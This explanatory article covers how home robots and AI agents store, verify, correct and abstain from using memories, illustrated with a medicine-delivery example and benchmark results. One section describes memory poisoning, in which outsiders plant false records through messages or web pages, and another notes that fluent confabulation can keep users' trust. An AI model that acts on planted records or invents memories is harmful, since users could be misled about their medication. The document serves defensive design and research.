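*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports a related problem with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. When Spot's vision model failed to find an object it had seen before, looking again from nearby added very little evidence, because the new results largely repeated the old ones. Spot could get the same series of results whether the object was still there or somebody had removed it.

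The merged boxes come from a rule that normally helps by stopping each new sighting of a pill box from creating another record in the store. By default, eMEM, the system built by Rasheed and Kabtoul, merges two objects if their names have a similarity above 0.85 and they are within 5 metres of each other. It averages their positions, adds up their sightings and extends the dates to cover both.

Two boxes labelled "pill box" have a label similarity of 1, so the software would merge their records even if the boxes were 4 metres apart. The merged record has more sightings than either original, and nothing in it shows that there were two boxes. To separate the records, the software would need the original images, or at least a list of which sightings went into the merged record. With a stricter rule, the software would record one box as two if it moved.

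### How false records multiply

A robot that answers from its own records and saves the answers can keep producing new copies of an error. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop with simulated facts. At each of 150 steps, a language model received a random sample from a store, answered a question and saved its answer in the same store. The software never deleted anything.

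The stores usually ended up either largely cleared of false records or almost full of them. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only about eight finished in between. In the worst runs, the false share was close to 99.4%, the highest possible because the one true record from the start was still there. More capable models did not prevent this. In a test of larger models, 85% of runs ended with a mostly false store, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

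The researchers added a check that accepted a new record only if it agreed with existing ones, but the share of false records rose to 99.3% with every model. Once most records are false, a true one is likely to conflict with them and be rejected. In the robot's case, such a check would reject the accurate entry "no delivery, drawer jammed" because it conflicts with "takes medicine at eight every day".

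The same number of verified records helped more when added at the beginning than when added later. This suggests that a robot's records need the closest checking during its first weeks in a home.

The models copied false records less often when they knew the subject. In a test on real facts, such as the capitals of countries, where every record in the store was false, the copying rate fell from 71% for the least familiar facts to 41% for the best known. A home robot's model has no general knowledge of whether this morning's delivery took place, so its situation is closer to that of the least familiar facts. But these rates come from an artificial store with random retrieval. Ranking records by similarity, as many real systems do, changed the share of runs with a mostly false store by 50 percentage points. The experiment shows that false records can multiply as models read and copy them, but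 it can't be used to predict how often this happens in homes.

### Source monitoring in people

People also confuse the sources of their memories. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for working out whether a memory came from perception, another person or one's own imagination. Reality monitoring is the part that separates perceived events from imagined ones.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) summarises research on how people distinguish memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental effort. People use these differences to judge where a memory came from. An idea that came to mind easily leaves few traces of effort, so a person may later mistake it for something they saw or heard.

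Word lists reliably produce this error. In a 1995 experiment, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott gave people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". Many later falsely remembered seeing "sleep" on the list. People make this mistake more often as the number of related words on the list increases.

In other experiments, participants either read a pair of words or read the first and make up the second. Later, they have to say where the second word came from. They do well above chance but often claim to have read a word they made up. They are as certain of these wrong answers as they are when they correctly say they made up a word.

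A machine doesn't have to rely on such clues, because its software can save the source with each record. The log could mark one entry as a reading from a sensor in the gripper and another as the language model's reply. The woman's robot went wrong because its log didn't record sources.

### eMEM-Bench

In June 2026, Rasheed and Kabtoul published the memory system eMEM along with eMEM-Bench, a test for robots based on experiments like these. They recorded tours of 20 simulated houses, played them into eMEM and had a language model use it to answer 988 questions. The questions come in eight groups, each based on a finding about human memory. eMEM scored 80.8 out of 100 overall.

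One group adapted the word lists to objects in rooms. If a kitchen contains a counter, a sink, a fridge and a kettle, a model may also report a microwave, because kitchens usually have one. The researchers asked about four objects from a room and a related object that wasn't there. eMEM scored 86.7 on 60 such questions.

That score is less impressive than it looks. If the final questions kept the ratio of four present objects to one absent one, a system that always answered yes would score 80. Twelve questions would then be about absent objects, and eMEM's eight errors could all be among them. A separate score for absent objects would show how many were.

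Another group of questions tests source monitoring, such as whether the system learned about the bread from a written scene description or from the object detector. eMEM scored 78.6 on 70 questions. It labels every observation with the program that produced it, so the answer is in the store, but the model doesn't always find it. On a subset of 22 questions, eMEM scored 83.0, compared with 61.4 for a plain store searched by meaning and time.

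Both sources in these questions are vision programs that actually processed the scene. The test doesn't check whether a record came from a camera or the robot made it up, so it wouldn't detect the invented delivery.

### Why a test needs absent objects

If a test asks only about 100 objects that a robot has seen, the robot can score 100% without using its memory by always answering yes. Adding 100 objects that were never there would reveal this, because always answering yes would then score 50%.

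eMEM-Bench does this in its largest group, the 480 yes-or-no questions asked after simulated delays of up to a year. Half concern objects that appear only in other houses. eMEM's wrong yes answers to these, which stayed near 15.5% throughout the year, came from a handful of objects with similar names, such as "key chain" and "keys". Old false matches therefore didn't fade as the software cleaned up its store.

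The effect of a 15.5% error rate depends on how often the objects people ask about are present. If half are present, about 87% of the robot's yes answers will be right. If only one in ten is present, 100 questions will produce about ten correct yes answers and 14 wrong ones. The second case is more relevant to a home, because people tend to ask about things they can't find.

Rasheed and Kabtoul tested their own system on their own benchmark, and another language model, Gemma 3, graded the answers. Using a model as the grader should matter little for yes-or-no questions but could affect the scores for longer answers. The researchers checked every question by hand and used the same grader for all the systems, which makes the comparisons more reliable than the individual scores.

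### Telling the model's words from the user's

In July 2026 Ranjan and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish their own words from a user's, using word pairs from the human research. In half the trials the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half it received only the first and made up the second. It then had to label the second word as the user's or its own and rate its confidence.

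The six models were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and four variants of Gemma 3 (two sizes, each in two versions). All were open models that the team could run on its own computers.

When the question came right after each pair, every model identified all of its own words, which was easy because the word was still visible. Results for the user's words varied more. Llama 3.3 identified at least 94% of them, while the smallest Gemma model fell to 48% when the task was spread over several messages. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the user's, and when they did, they usually got the source wrong too.

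In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. In half the runs it also received feedback on every answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models.

| Condition | User's words | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 | 57.4 |
| Feedback | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

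Most of the models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without feedback, they tended to attribute their own words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 did this with all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed the tendency but didn't raise the overall average, and it made the smallest Gemma model answer the wrong way round. Llama 3.3 was much better than the rest at telling the two sources apart. Across the models, confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right.

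A home robot could invent the claim "I brought it at eight" and an hour later tell the woman, "You said you had your tablets at eight." The invention would then look much better supported, because she would seem to have confirmed it. The experiment used single words and fairly small models that are well behind those in use in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But designers need not depend on that, because chat software already tracks who wrote each message and can copy that information into every record it saves.

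### Records planted by outsiders

An outsider can also deliberately put a false record into a machine's memory, for example through a message or web page that the agent reads during another task. Engineers call this memory poisoning. The record may have no effect until a search retrieves it weeks later.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, ICML 2026) identifies four channels through which text can reach an agent's memory and groups memory-poisoning attacks into six classes. Agents that saved and retrieved records more readily were easier to attack. Existing defences against malicious instructions in a prompt did not cover these attacks, and checking only new messages can't reveal a false record saved earlier.

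A planted record and an honest error can look identical in the store, and both spread through summaries. Keeping the original wording helps with honest errors, because people and models often express doubt when they are unsure, but it helps less with planted records, because an attacker can write a confident sentence. An attacker can also choose to falsify the fact that will do the most damage, whereas honest errors occur wherever the robot is wrong.

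A second source helps in both cases, unless the same mistake or attacker has corrupted it too. When Kwon let the agent consult a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made no wrong decisions. When the models were told to distrust their memory but had no directory, they referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

### Withdrawing a false record and its consequences

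Once the woman discovers that there was no delivery on Monday, deleting the log entry still leaves the summary "takes medicine at eight every day" in the store, along with any reminder schedule that the robot based on it. The software can find these records only if it has saved their provenance, meaning the link from each record to the observation, message or inference it came from.

*MemTX* (2026) describes how software can follow these links. The software starts from the false record and finds everything derived from it, directly or through other records. It revokes false beliefs and sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It reverses actions where it can and lists those it can't. In the woman's case, it would rebuild the weekly summary from the six genuine entries.

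Some conclusions drawn partly from a false record should be kept because other evidence supports them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) adds a check for this independent support before rolling anything back. For example, a robot's summary might say that it usually brings the medicine at eight, based on six real deliveries and a false entry for Monday. The six deliveries still support the summary, but the summary mustn't count as support for Monday's entry, because it was partly based on that entry.

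The order of the steps also matters. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) withdraw every affected record before repairing any, so that the agent can't act on one that hasn't been repaired yet. In their tests, between 69.8% and 94.3% of invalid records remained exposed without this procedure, and none did with it, provided that every link was on file. That second result is nearly guaranteed, since software that has all the links can hide everything they lead to. A more informative result is that the method recovered over 91% of the valid replacements with only 57% to 76% of the repair work that a complete rebuild would need.

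Real stores often lack these links, and MemTX can't repair a conclusion without a record of where it came from. It also can't undo physical events, such as someone swallowing tablets. *MEME* (2026) tested whether memory systems carry a change through to related facts, and none did with default settings. According to Ding and colleagues, the systems answered about 3% of such questions correctly. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting it to the other fact, but failed to find the change or to use it.

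In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) found that removing a wrong record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. The software should therefore replace Monday's entry with a note that the delivery is unconfirmed. If the evidence against a record is weak, a robot can stop acting on it without deleting it. In all three situations tested in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, this method stopped the robot Spot from repeatedly heading for an outdated location.

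Ding and colleagues point out in their June 2026 survey that eMEM-Bench does not test whether a system removes a hallucinated object from a plan that relied on it. All eight of the benchmark's groups test question answering, and none requires the system to withdraw a record. Two related abilities are checking a belief before it triggers an irreversible movement and tracing a physical mistake back to the record that caused it. Ding and colleagues write of these, "No embodied benchmark in the corpus scores this". The corpus is the survey's 435 works, only 27 of which include any way to undo changes to memory. WorldLines, the household test by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer because it includes questions about a mistaken coffee setting and its correction and also scores the robot's plans, but it doesn't score the removal of conclusions based on the mistake.

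Two newer studies fill part of the gap. *REMM* (October 2026) includes 51 trials with physical robots, some of which test whether the robot cancels a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it and then schedules the right repair. These conclusions concern the current task, such as where to pour something, rather than month-old summaries. In *SPARK* (November 2026), a system revisits doubtful places to fix wrong labels and missing objects in its memory, which improved its answers to 158 questions about four simulated outdoor areas.

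A test for the woman's robot would have to run longer. The researchers could place one false delivery in the log, let the robot write its weekly summaries, and tell it about the error a month later. They would count how many conclusions based on that delivery the robot still used, and how many true conclusions it had discarded along with the false ones.

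## Detecting a gap, checking the evidence and admitting ignorance

Somebody has to notice a false record before it can be withdrawn. When the woman asks about her medicine at noon, the robot has to decide whether its records are good enough to answer her. A designer can put six checks between her question and the reply: whether the memory store is working properly, whether it holds a record, where the record came from, whether the record is recent enough, whether the robot can look again, and whether it should answer, ask her, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying "I have no record of that".

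### Six checks on two questions

"Where is my medicine?" and "Did you bring it to me this morning?" need separate treatment because a robot can usually answer only the first by looking. The table shows how the checks apply to both questions on an imaginary morning.

| Check | "Where is my medicine?" | "Did you bring it to me this morning?" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the store healthy? | The map loaded, and the robot has its position | The log loaded, but one entry from around eight is missing |
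| Is there a record? | A sighting of the pill box on the hall shelf at 8:10 | No entry for a delivery today |
| Where did it come from? | The robot's camera | The only related note is the language model's own summary, "takes medicine at eight every day" |
| Is it recent enough? | It is nearly four hours old, and people often move the box | A delivery record would not go out of date |
| Can the robot look again? | Yes, in about a minute | It can't see the delivery, but it can look inside the pill box |
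| What should it do? | Look, then answer | Abstain, and suggest what she can check |

The health check comes first because a search of a damaged log can come back empty even if the event happened. Checksums and numbered entries can reveal the damage, but the software also has to pass the result to the language model, for example as the line "log incomplete between 7:50 and 8:20".

The robot should also search by place and time before it concludes that there is no record.

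If the robot checked only for a related note, the summary about eight o'clock would pass. But its provenance shows that the model inferred it from earlier days, so the robot can't use it to establish what happened today. The robot can't safely answer "no" either, because the missing entry might have recorded the delivery.

Looking in the pill box could still help. If the box has a compartment for each day and this morning's tablets are still there, she hasn't taken them, which is probably what she most needs to know. An empty compartment is weaker evidence that she has taken them, partly because somebody may have forgotten to fill it.

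A good reply to the second question would therefore be: "I have no record of a delivery this morning, and part of my log is missing. Please check today's compartment before you take anything." This is more useful than "I don't know" because she learns that the log is incomplete and what to check.

### What an abstention costs

In a hypothetical test, people ask the robot 100 questions about the past. If it answers all of them, it gets 72 right and 28 wrong. If it answers only when it finds a supporting record, it gives 68 answers, three of them wrong, and abstains 32 times. The error rate among its answers falls from 28% to 4.4% (3/68).

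The robot also gives fewer correct answers, 65 instead of 72. The seven lost answers were lucky guesses or reasonable estimates that would have helped the people who asked. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

Let asking the person cost 1 point, a wrong answer cost C points and a correct answer cost nothing. If the robot has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It should answer only if that is less than 1:

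p > 1 − 1/C

If an error is 20 times as bad as asking, the robot should answer only when it is more than 95% confident. Kalai and colleagues use similar arithmetic to score tests, but here the designer sets the ratio according to how much harm a mistake would do in the home.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Asks or abstains | Total cost at C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 72 | 28 | 0 | 560 |
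| Answer only with a record | 65 | 3 | 32 | 92 |
| Always ask | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Requiring a record gives a far lower total penalty than answering every question, but only a slightly lower one than never answering. Of the answers the robot gives, 95.6% are correct, barely above the threshold. If the penalty for an error were 25 times the penalty for asking, the total would be 107 points and the robot would do better to ask every time.

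The robot can improve on this by treating some records as weaker evidence than others. Suppose ten of the 68 answers rest on summaries alone, and these ten include two of the three errors. If the robot also asks in those ten cases, it gives 58 answers with one error and asks 42 times, for a total penalty of 62 points. Checking provenance therefore reduces the penalty by nearly a third.

C should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong guess about where the scissors are wastes a minute, but a wrong answer about whether someone has taken their tablets could lead to a seriously harmful double dose. C might therefore be 100 for a question about tablets, and the robot would need 99% confidence to answer.

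### Estimating confidence by repeating the question

To apply this rule, the robot needs an estimate of p. One approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in 2024, developed the best-known version. Its software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "at eight" and "8:00 this morning" count as one answer. It then calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

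entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If five of ten answers are "at eight", three are "at nine" and two are "I didn't", the entropy is about 1.5. If all ten are "at eight", it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

A low entropy is much less informative. If a robot always answers "at eight" from habit, its answers have an entropy of 0 even over a hundred samples, so the software would accept them.

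An engineer can test for this kind of error by changing the evidence instead of just repeating the question. If the log shows a delivery at 8:00, the software can make a temporary copy that shows 8:40 and ask the model again using the copy. A model that uses the log will answer "8:40", while one that relies on the routine may still answer "8:00". This takes one extra run instead of ten, but it can't show whether the record is true.

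The more recent *BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, October 2026), which describes a memory system for robots, gives repetition a smaller role. To train the model that writes the system's records, the researchers ran an earlier version of it four times on each training video. Items that appeared in at least two runs became candidates for what the model should have saved. Because agreement between runs showed only how consistently the model recorded an item, not whether it was true, a larger model checked the candidates against the original video frames. The researchers dropped any that the frames contradicted.

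If the recording model mistakes dishwasher tablets for medicine in all four runs, the check against the frames can still catch the error. The check fails if the larger model makes the same mistake, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of the system.

### Linking each record to its evidence

Each state record in BetaMem includes an object, a property such as its location, and a value. It separately stores when the robot observed the fact, the period for which the fact held, and when the software saved it. The remaining fields are a confidence value, links to the original observations, a revision number, and a status of observed, inferred, conflicting, stale or unknown.

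The ObsMem system by Zhang and colleagues also marks how much a robot can rely on a location, but BetaMem adds a way to inspect the original evidence. One tool searches the records, and another opens the image or recording behind a record. If the software has deleted that image or reduced its quality, the tool reports this, and the robot can lower its confidence.

The robot uses an old record only to decide where to search. In the paper's example, the robot has an image of somebody putting a key in a drawer. It goes to the drawer, opens it and sees the key before it confirms the location. It would check the hall shelf for the pill box in the same way.

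The researchers tested some of these features by removing them one at a time. The full system correctly answered 48.1% of the questions on M3-Bench-robot, a test about long videos from a robot's point of view. The score fell to 38.6% without links from summaries to the original spoken words, and to 42.3% without a check that compared the written events with the images.

BetaMem also had a mixed result on EmbodiedMemory-Bench, the test by Liang and colleagues that includes moved objects and locked drawers. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, it completed 60.7% of the tasks about moved objects, while Liang and colleagues had reported 26.6% for the model alone. It completed only 9.1% of the tasks about actions that had failed before, slightly fewer than the model alone, so links to evidence evidently don't ensure that a robot learns from failed actions, such as trying to open a locked drawer.

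A robot also needs rules for what it may do in response to a retrieved record. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (July 2026), a report from the robot maker Astribot, describes PHILIA, an assistant that can control several robots. PHILIA is built on OpenClaw, the agent software involved in Summer Yue's email incident, and keeps its long-term memory in text files that people can read and edit.

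PHILIA treats a retrieved memory as context for planning, not as a command or the only source of truth about the room. If a user once said they preferred sugar-free drinks and later asks for afternoon tea, the assistant retrieves the preference, has the robot look at what is on the table, and only then requests a movement. Before the robot moves, separate software checks that the user has permission, that any required confirmation has arrived, and that the robot is ready, including that it has a working connection, a usable map and a known position.

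These checks apply only to physical actions, but a false statement such as "Yes, I brought it at eight" can do as much harm as a bad grasp. A designer using PHILIA's approach in a home robot could add a similar check for claims about the past, so that the robot can't say it delivered medicine unless the software finds a matching log entry.

Astribot's measurements test whether the assistant sent each of 483 requests to the right place, so they don't show how well the memory works. With the model in regular use, Claude Opus 4.6, the assistant sent none of 115 ordinary conversational requests to a robot. When a request named a particular robot, it picked the right one 83% of the time.

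### Systems that abstain too often

A test of abstention needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, or a system could pass by always abstaining.

In *MEMORA*, Yu, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built such a test from 45 hours of video that 18 people had recorded in their own kitchens with body-worn cameras. It has 2,763 multiple-choice questions about habits, preferences and past events, such as how a person usually checks food in a pan. Every question has four ordinary answers and a fifth option, "information not available", which is correct for 551 questions. The researchers created these 551 by taking questions about one person and inserting another person's name, so that the second person's recordings shouldn't support any of the four ordinary answers. Some people may share a habit by chance, so one of the ordinary answers may be defensible for a few of these questions.

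The researchers compared four ways of organising the memory, covering four of the participants. The systems chose "information not available" for 35.7% to 70.6% of the questions, although that answer was correct for only about a fifth of the full set. The researchers' own system, also called MEMORA, chose it least often and was the most accurate, with 42.0% accuracy.

With the model Gemma-4-31B, MEMORA recognised about 80% of the unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on nearly half of the answerable ones. These estimates follow from the full results. MEMORA answered 1,234 questions and abstained on the rest. It got 67.7% of those answers right, or about 835. Over all 2,763 questions it got 46.1% right, or about 1,274. The difference of roughly 440 must be correct abstentions.

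Yu and colleagues give more prominence to a score of 74.5%. It covers only the 1,122 questions that the model got wrong without any memory and on which MEMORA did not abstain. That score is useful for comparing what different memories contribute, but on the full test, MEMORA trailed the best competing system with three of the four models.

Poor notes probably cause many of the abstentions. When the researchers replaced the model that edits the notes with a weaker one, the share of "information not available" answers rose from 42.8% to 62.3%. If so, making the system answer more often would mostly add wrong guesses, while better notes would let it answer more questions correctly.

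BetaMem did much better at this on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long written conversations. It got 89.9% of 446 unanswerable questions right and 92.1% of 1,540 answerable ones, so it wasn't simply abstaining on most questions. But LoCoMo's conversations are already text, whereas MEMORA first has to extract its facts from video.

### Finding the step where an error began

Correcting a robot's wrong answer leaves the cause in place, so BetaMem proposes a procedure for repairing the rule behind the error. Suppose somebody moves the pill box to the kitchen at nine and the robot photographs it there, but at noon the robot still goes to the hall. A language model checks the earlier steps in order: whether the robot observed the move, whether it kept the image, whether the search found the image, whether the model inspected it, and whether the software treated the older sighting as out of date.

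If the last step failed, the model might propose a shorter validity period for sightings of pill boxes. The software then replays recorded episodes, once with the old rule and once with the new one. These episodes must be different from the ones that led to the proposal. The new rule passes only if it reduces this kind of failure by an amount set in advance, causes few or no additional unsupported changes to memory, and stays within limits on storage and delay. If it passes, it goes through a limited trial, and the software keeps the old rule in case it has to switch back to it.

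The replay is a sensible safeguard because a rule that fixes one mistake can easily cause others. But BetaMem's published experiments don't test the procedure, and the first stage requires a model to identify the step that failed.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do that. They collected 693 records of language agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps each, and the final answer was wrong in 443 of them. People marked where each error began, meaning the first step whose correction would have led to the right answer. The researchers then gave 13 models the complete records and asked them to find that step.

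The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the error in 41.1% of cases, while random guessing would succeed in 8.7%. Tool-use errors, such as leaving out a necessary command or giving it the wrong details, were the hardest to find. Five leading commercial models found an average of only 11.6% of them. A robot makes this kind of error when it reports a delivery without having sent the command to its arm.

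Longer records also made the task harder. Three of the models averaged 29.9% on records of up to five steps and 11.4% on records of 11 or more. A household robot may take hundreds of steps in a morning.

Showing the models one step at a time and asking at each step whether an error had occurred raised the average for three models from 24.3% to 36.6%. It also nearly tripled the text they had to process, from about 6,300 to 17,500 tokens per record. It didn't improve their ability to tell whether a record contained any error.

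These figures probably understate what a robot could achieve today, because the models date from 2025 and the researchers removed the cases on which four models agreed, leaving the harder ones. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. Still, a designer shouldn't let a model's diagnosis change a rule without the replay.

### How people respond to a robot's failures

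The cost rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking, but the actual penalty depends partly on what people think of a robot that hesitates. To study this, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. This gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

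About 30 people saw each version of the first video. The table shows how their average score changed afterwards.

| What the robot did | Change after the failure | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
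| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 |

A robot that smoothly did the wrong thing generally lost less credit than one that visibly got stuck. In an early version of the study, 42% of participants took the flask in the bin for a success. This suggests that a robot may harm its reputation less by fluently inventing a memory than by honestly pausing. A company that judged its robots only by users' confidence in them could end up rewarding confabulation.

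However, the evidence for a difference between the failures is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the difference narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (q = 0.068, where q < 0.05 was required). The frozen robot also said nothing, so we can't tell from this study how people would respond to "I have no record of that". The last column is more encouraging, because people were about as confident after a freeze followed by success as after an immediate success. A robot that says "Let me check" and then gives the right answer may therefore lose none of people's confidence.

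In two online experiments with 227 participants, *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) found that a faulty robot that talked avoided almost all the loss of trust seen with a silent one. This is useful if the robot explains a real gap, but a talkative robot may also keep people's trust without deserving it.

Apologies seem to increase trust in robots, though researchers disagree about how much. In a survey reported in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust when a robot acknowledged its mistakes and apologised. But people may say they value an apology without relying on the robot any more.

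*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked the same people's trust in a robot through success, failure and apology. In a delivery task, their average trust score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology made people feel better about the exchange but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The apology worked less well when the robot's job was to gather information, which is closer to answering a question about what happened this morning.

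After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again, but after two, only 63% were. The researchers suggest that after repeated errors, a robot should switch to a more careful mode in which it checks its work or asks a person to confirm it. A home robot that has given two wrong answers about medicine could stop answering such questions from memory until someone has inspected its log.

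These studies cover errors, freezes and apologies. A more relevant test would compare a robot that invents a delivery of tablets with one that admits it has no record and suggests looking in the pill box. It should measure what people then do about their tablets, because trust in the robot is only useful if it leads them to the right decision.

### Delay, battery life and tired owners

Every check takes time. PHILIA handles the simplest requests in about a millisecond and takes a median of 3.6 seconds to match a more complicated one to a robot and a skill. When the assistant has to reason about a request and use a robot, the median is 25 seconds, and one request in ten takes more than 57 seconds. Somebody asking about medicine can wait that long, but PHILIA sends stop commands directly to the robot without planning because they are too urgent to delay.

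BetaMem does most of its processing before anybody asks a question. In its efficiency test, processing ten video frames took an average of 7.6 seconds. An average video had about 300 of these ten-frame groups, which would take 38 minutes to process one after another. The memory took up about 57 megabytes for each half-hour of video, or almost 1.4 gigabytes for a 12-hour day. At that rate an 8-gigabyte chip would fill up in six days, so a robot that links its records to evidence still has to choose which evidence to delete.

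Looking again uses battery power. If a trip to the hall and back takes two minutes and a charge lasts two hours, making a trip for each of the 100 questions in the earlier example would take 200 minutes, or more than one and a half charges. Making trips only for the 32 questions without a record would take 64 minutes, over half a charge. The robot can avoid most of these trips by photographing the shelf whenever it passes. It should make a special trip only when the answer matters and a new look could change it.

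An owner who has to answer 32 questions a day may lose patience and start saying "yes" without listening, and then her confirmation no longer protects her. As she tires, each question becomes a greater burden. If the burden of a question doubles and the harm from an error stays the same, the confidence the robot needs to answer without asking her falls from 95% to 90%. The robot should therefore guess more freely about cups and scissors, where errors do little harm, so that she still pays attention when it asks about tablets.

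The robot could also ask at a better time. When it hands over the medicine at eight, it can ask once whether she has taken it, then save her reply with the time and a reading from its gripper sensor. At noon it would have a record of the delivery and her reply, and it wouldn't need to ask again.
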